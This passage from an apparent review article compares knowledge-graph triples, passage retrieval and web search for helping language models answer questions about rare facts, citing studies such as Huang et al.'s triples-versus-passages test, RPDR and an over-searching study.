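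Software can also use the model's uncertainty to decide whether to look something up, but measuring it usually takes extra calls to the model. Marina and colleagues tried to predict the need for a lookup from 27 signals from outside the model, including page views and the number of triples about each entity in the question. These signals worked about as well as the uncertainty measures and needed no extra calls.

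Neither approach captured much of the possible gain, though. On TriviaQA, choosing perfectly when to search would have raised accuracy from 63.6% to 73.6%. The best existing method reached 66.6%, and page views gave 63.2%, slightly worse than never searching. No real system could reach 73.6%, because that would require knowing in advance which answer was right. The choice also matters less for rare facts. If a model gets few answers right without searching, then searching can spoil only a few, so searching every time is reasonable.

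A reasoning model can also search partway through its thinking. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that searches when the model seems to have reached a gap in its knowledge. Facts that connect two entities, such as the county that contains an obscure botanist's birthplace, accounted for 41% of the method's improvement over searching at fixed intervals. Of the method's failures, 31% occurred when search results arrived while the model was still working out how to approach the problem, and another 18% occurred when the results contradicted reasoning that was already sound.

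More searching doesn't always help either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes, in its literature review, a fact-checking system called FIRE that decides at each step whether to search again or give a verdict. Forcing it to search more raised the cost without improving accuracy.

### Triples or passages?

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering*, tested triples against text on questions about rare facts. They chose 2,000 Wikidata entities, 500 in each of four bands of popularity. Entities in the lowest band had 10 to 100 Wikipedia page views a month, and those in the highest had 10,000 to 100,000. GPT-4 then turned triples about these entities into 6,000 separate questions and a set of conversations. In one conversation, a question about what sport Zsolt Hirling is known for (rowing) is followed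 by "Was he part of any Olympic events?", so the software has to identify "he" as Hirling.

The models answered from memory alone, with ten short Wikipedia passages, with triples, or with both passages and triples. Contriever, a search program that compares texts by meaning, chose the passages. To find triples, an entity linker called TAGME matched names in the question to Wikidata entries, and a small model picked the five most relevant relations for each entry. The table shows the average share of expected answers that appeared in a response.

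| Model and task | Memory only | Passages | Triples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, separate questions | 31.8% | 41.8% | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), separate questions | 23.1% | 38.1% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3.5, conversations | 40.4% | 44.8% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), conversations | 31.2% | 37.0% | 51.1% | 51.6% |

Triples beat passages in all four popularity bands. Passages helped little in the two more popular bands, and sometimes lowered the score, but they helped more with rarer entities. Triples also used fewer prompt tokens, about 700 on average compared with about 1,000 for five passages.

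Adding passages to triples didn't help the models find more of the expected answers, but it made their responses in conversations slightly more reliable. Huang and colleagues used another model to score how strongly each response contradicted a reference answer, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored 0.190 from memory, 0.148 with passages, 0.096 with triples and 0.092 with both. The smaller Llama 2 model improved more, from 0.136 with triples to 0.104 with both.

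The test favours triples in several ways. All the answers came from Wikidata, and some may not appear in Wikipedia. The team left out entities with fewer than five triples, which are the ones a graph describes worst. They scored responses by looking for Wikidata's exact wording of the answer, so a model that copied a triple would match it, while one that paraphrased a passage might not.

Contriever was also a poor choice for rare entities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer to a PopQA question. For the rarest entities, the rate was 52.3% with Contriever and 62.6% with BM25, a much older method that matches words. BM25 can easily match an unusual name as a word, but Contriever compares meanings and may have had too few examples of the name in training to represent it well. For popular entities, Contriever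 was far ahead, at 80.0% to 53.8%.

The team then trained Contriever on questions about other obscure entities, and its success rate on the rarest ones rose to 74.5%. They selected training questions that a second model could reconstruct from the numbers Contriever uses to represent them, because they expected these to be easier to learn from. The new version was better at distinguishing similar names such as John X and John XIX, but still did poorly on unusual spellings such as Ernő Noskó, for which word matching worked better. The training questions resembled those in PopQA, so the improvement could be smaller on questions that people write.

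Better text search would reduce the advantage of triples, and so would gaps in the graph. Suppose GPT-3.5 scores 69.6% when the graph contains the fact and falls back on its memory, at 31.8%, when it doesn't. If the graph contains a share $c$ of the facts that people ask about, the expected score is

$$31.8 + 37.8c \text{ percent}.$$

The graph would need to contain about 26% of the facts to match the 41.8% that GPT-3.5 scored with passages. If better text search raised that score to 60%, the graph would need about 75%. This calculation assumes that irrelevant triples don't lower the score when the right one is missing. It still helps in choosing between a graph and text search, because a graph that has imported every film credit would easily reach either level of coverage, while one with a few basic facts about each village might reach neither.

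### Using a graph to find text

Systems such as GraphRAG build a graph from documents and use it to find or summarise relevant text. Comparisons tend to change the search method, the prompt and the answering model at the same time, so it is often hard to tell how much the graph contributes.

In *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering*, Shumao Sun (2026) compared two search methods on 1,986 questions about ten long conversations, keeping everything else the same. One method picked the 25 remarks closest in meaning to the question. The other used a graph that linked each remark to the people and things it mentioned, and to the remarks just before and after it. GPT-3.5 answered the questions in both versions.

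With the graph, the search found 84.5% of the necessary evidence, up from 79.7% without it. The answer score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, rose only from 42.1 to 42.6. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.2 to 1.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the answers improved.

The scoring may have hidden some improvement. One question asked how long Mel and her husband had been married. Without the links between neighbouring remarks, the search missed the key one, and GPT-3.5 gave a long, wrong answer that scored 0.429 because it shared words with the reference. With the links, it correctly answered "5 years" but scored only 0.364. Plain search had also already found most of the evidence, so the graph had limited room to help. Comparing remarks by meaning mattered much more than the graph. Using only the entity links lowered evidence recall by about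 17 points, while removing the entity scores from the full system lowered it by about 5.

This graph shows where people mentioned something, while Wikidata records a specific relation, such as place of birth. This kind of graph can lead a model to the right page of an archive, but the model still has to read the page to find the fact.

### Wrong entities, missing facts and conflicting evidence

Most of the failures to find triples in the test by Huang and colleagues came from entity linking. Their software found the right relation for 67.2% of the separate questions, and for 99.1% when they supplied the correct entity. In conversations, supplying the entity raised the figure from 56.0% to 84.6%, so the software also had trouble choosing the relation there. Better entity linking could therefore help more than a larger graph if the graph already contains the answers.

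In *Graph Embeddings to Empower Entity Retrieval*, Gerritse, Hasibi and de Vries (2025) used a graph to improve search results. Their system found entries by matching words, then moved up those closest in the graph to the entities it had recognised in the query. Queries whose entities were linked correctly gained the most, and those with wrong links gained the least. They also found that the graph should include as many entities as possible. If an obscure person has no entry, an entity linker may choose a better-known namesake instead.

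When a search fails, a model may answer anyway. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) examined 175 runs in which GPT-5 mini searched for evidence over several rounds. When the searches returned none of the relevant passages, the model wrote a plausible answer from whatever they did return. In one run, twelve rounds of searching produced 60 results but only 28 different documents. The test required an answer, so it doesn't show how often the model would have declined to answer if allowed.

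An empty result from a graph query should make a missing fact easier to notice. That advantage disappears if the software fetches every triple about an entity. A prompt that includes a village's population, area and postcode but not its mayor still gives the model material for a confident reply about the village.

The looked-up fact can also disagree with the model's memory. Suppose the two make mistakes independently and the lookup is right 80% of the time. If memory is right 90% of the time, only memory will be right on 18% of questions and only the lookup on 8%, so the model should keep its own answer when they disagree. If memory is right just 30% of the time, as it might be for rare facts, only memory will be right on 6% and only the lookup on 56%. The model should therefore usually believe the lookup about rare facts.

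A model may fail to detect that a fact is rare, as when GPT-4 confused the two novels called *Choke*. If a triple names Stuart Woods as the author, a model that relies on its memory of popular facts could reject the triple as wrong. Including the publication date and a short description with the triple would make it clearer that there are two books.

### Web search as the main rival

Web search is the strongest alternative to a graph for many rare facts, because it lets a model read local news sites and specialist databases that no general graph has imported. The model can also find explanations, which graphs seldom contain.

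Searching can also make a model more willing to answer questions that have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. With search, models correctly abstained on about 48% of the unanswerable questions, down from about 54%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3 with 3 billion parameters, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of about 2.5 points, so for most of these models the drop was small compared with the gain in accuracy.

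Xie and colleagues also found that search doubled, on average, the computation used per correct response, counting both right answers and correct abstentions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini improved greatly with the first search and stopped improving after about seven. Beyond that point, computation per correct response kept rising, and the model abstained correctly less often. Models abstained more reliably when the search results included statements that something was unknown or untrue. Graphs contain few negative statements, so they would rarely provide such evidence.

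This is only indirect evidence about web searches for rare facts. Wikipedia is cleaner than the open web and covers fewer obscure subjects. The models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. A question about a future World Cup is also easier to recognise as unanswerable than one about a villager whose birth date nobody published. On the open web, a model would probably find more of the rare facts, but also more irrelevant or mistaken pages.

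A graph works better than text search when a question depends on a complete list. To count the municipalities in a country with more than 5,000 people, a web-searching model has to find a suitable table or read thousands of pages. If a graph has imported the official figures, one query can return the count. A graph also has separate entries for two people with the same name, whereas a web search for an obscure person may mainly return pages about a famous namesake.

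### Who should store what?

Sun and colleagues, who created Head-to-Tail, propose "Dual Neural KGs", which would store facts in two forms. Popular facts would be kept both as triples, which people can inspect, and in a model's weights, for quick recall. Less popular and recent facts might be kept only as triples, which the model would look up when needed. This reserves lookups for the questions on which the model's memory is weakest, where they are most likely to help.

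The main objection, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, is that many of those triples don't exist. Someone would have to extract or import the missing facts and check them. Models have also improved since they proposed this in 2023. Gemini 3 Pro encodes nearly all of WikiProfile's rare facts, so fewer facts need to be stored outside the weights just because a model lacks them. But it still often fails to recall them without thinking, and its weights provide no sources. Both are good reasons to keep triples even for facts that a model has stored.

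Another approach is to choose the source after a question is asked. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems in which the model decides whether to consult a text index, a knowledge graph or a database. This avoids sorting facts into stores in advance. For a question about an obscure village, the system could query a graph first and search the web if that returned nothing. But the model has to detect when it lacks a fact, and the TriviaQA results show that existing methods are far from doing this reliably. A second search also adds time and computation whenever the first one fails.

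A graph can also help by providing training data for text search. *RPDR* used training questions made from Wikidata triples about little-read pages, and they made a text search program much better at finding rare entities. The graph needs enough examples to train the program, but it doesn't need to contain the fact that a user wants. The answer comes from a passage, which can include context that a triple leaves out, but the user can't run the precise queries that a graph allows.
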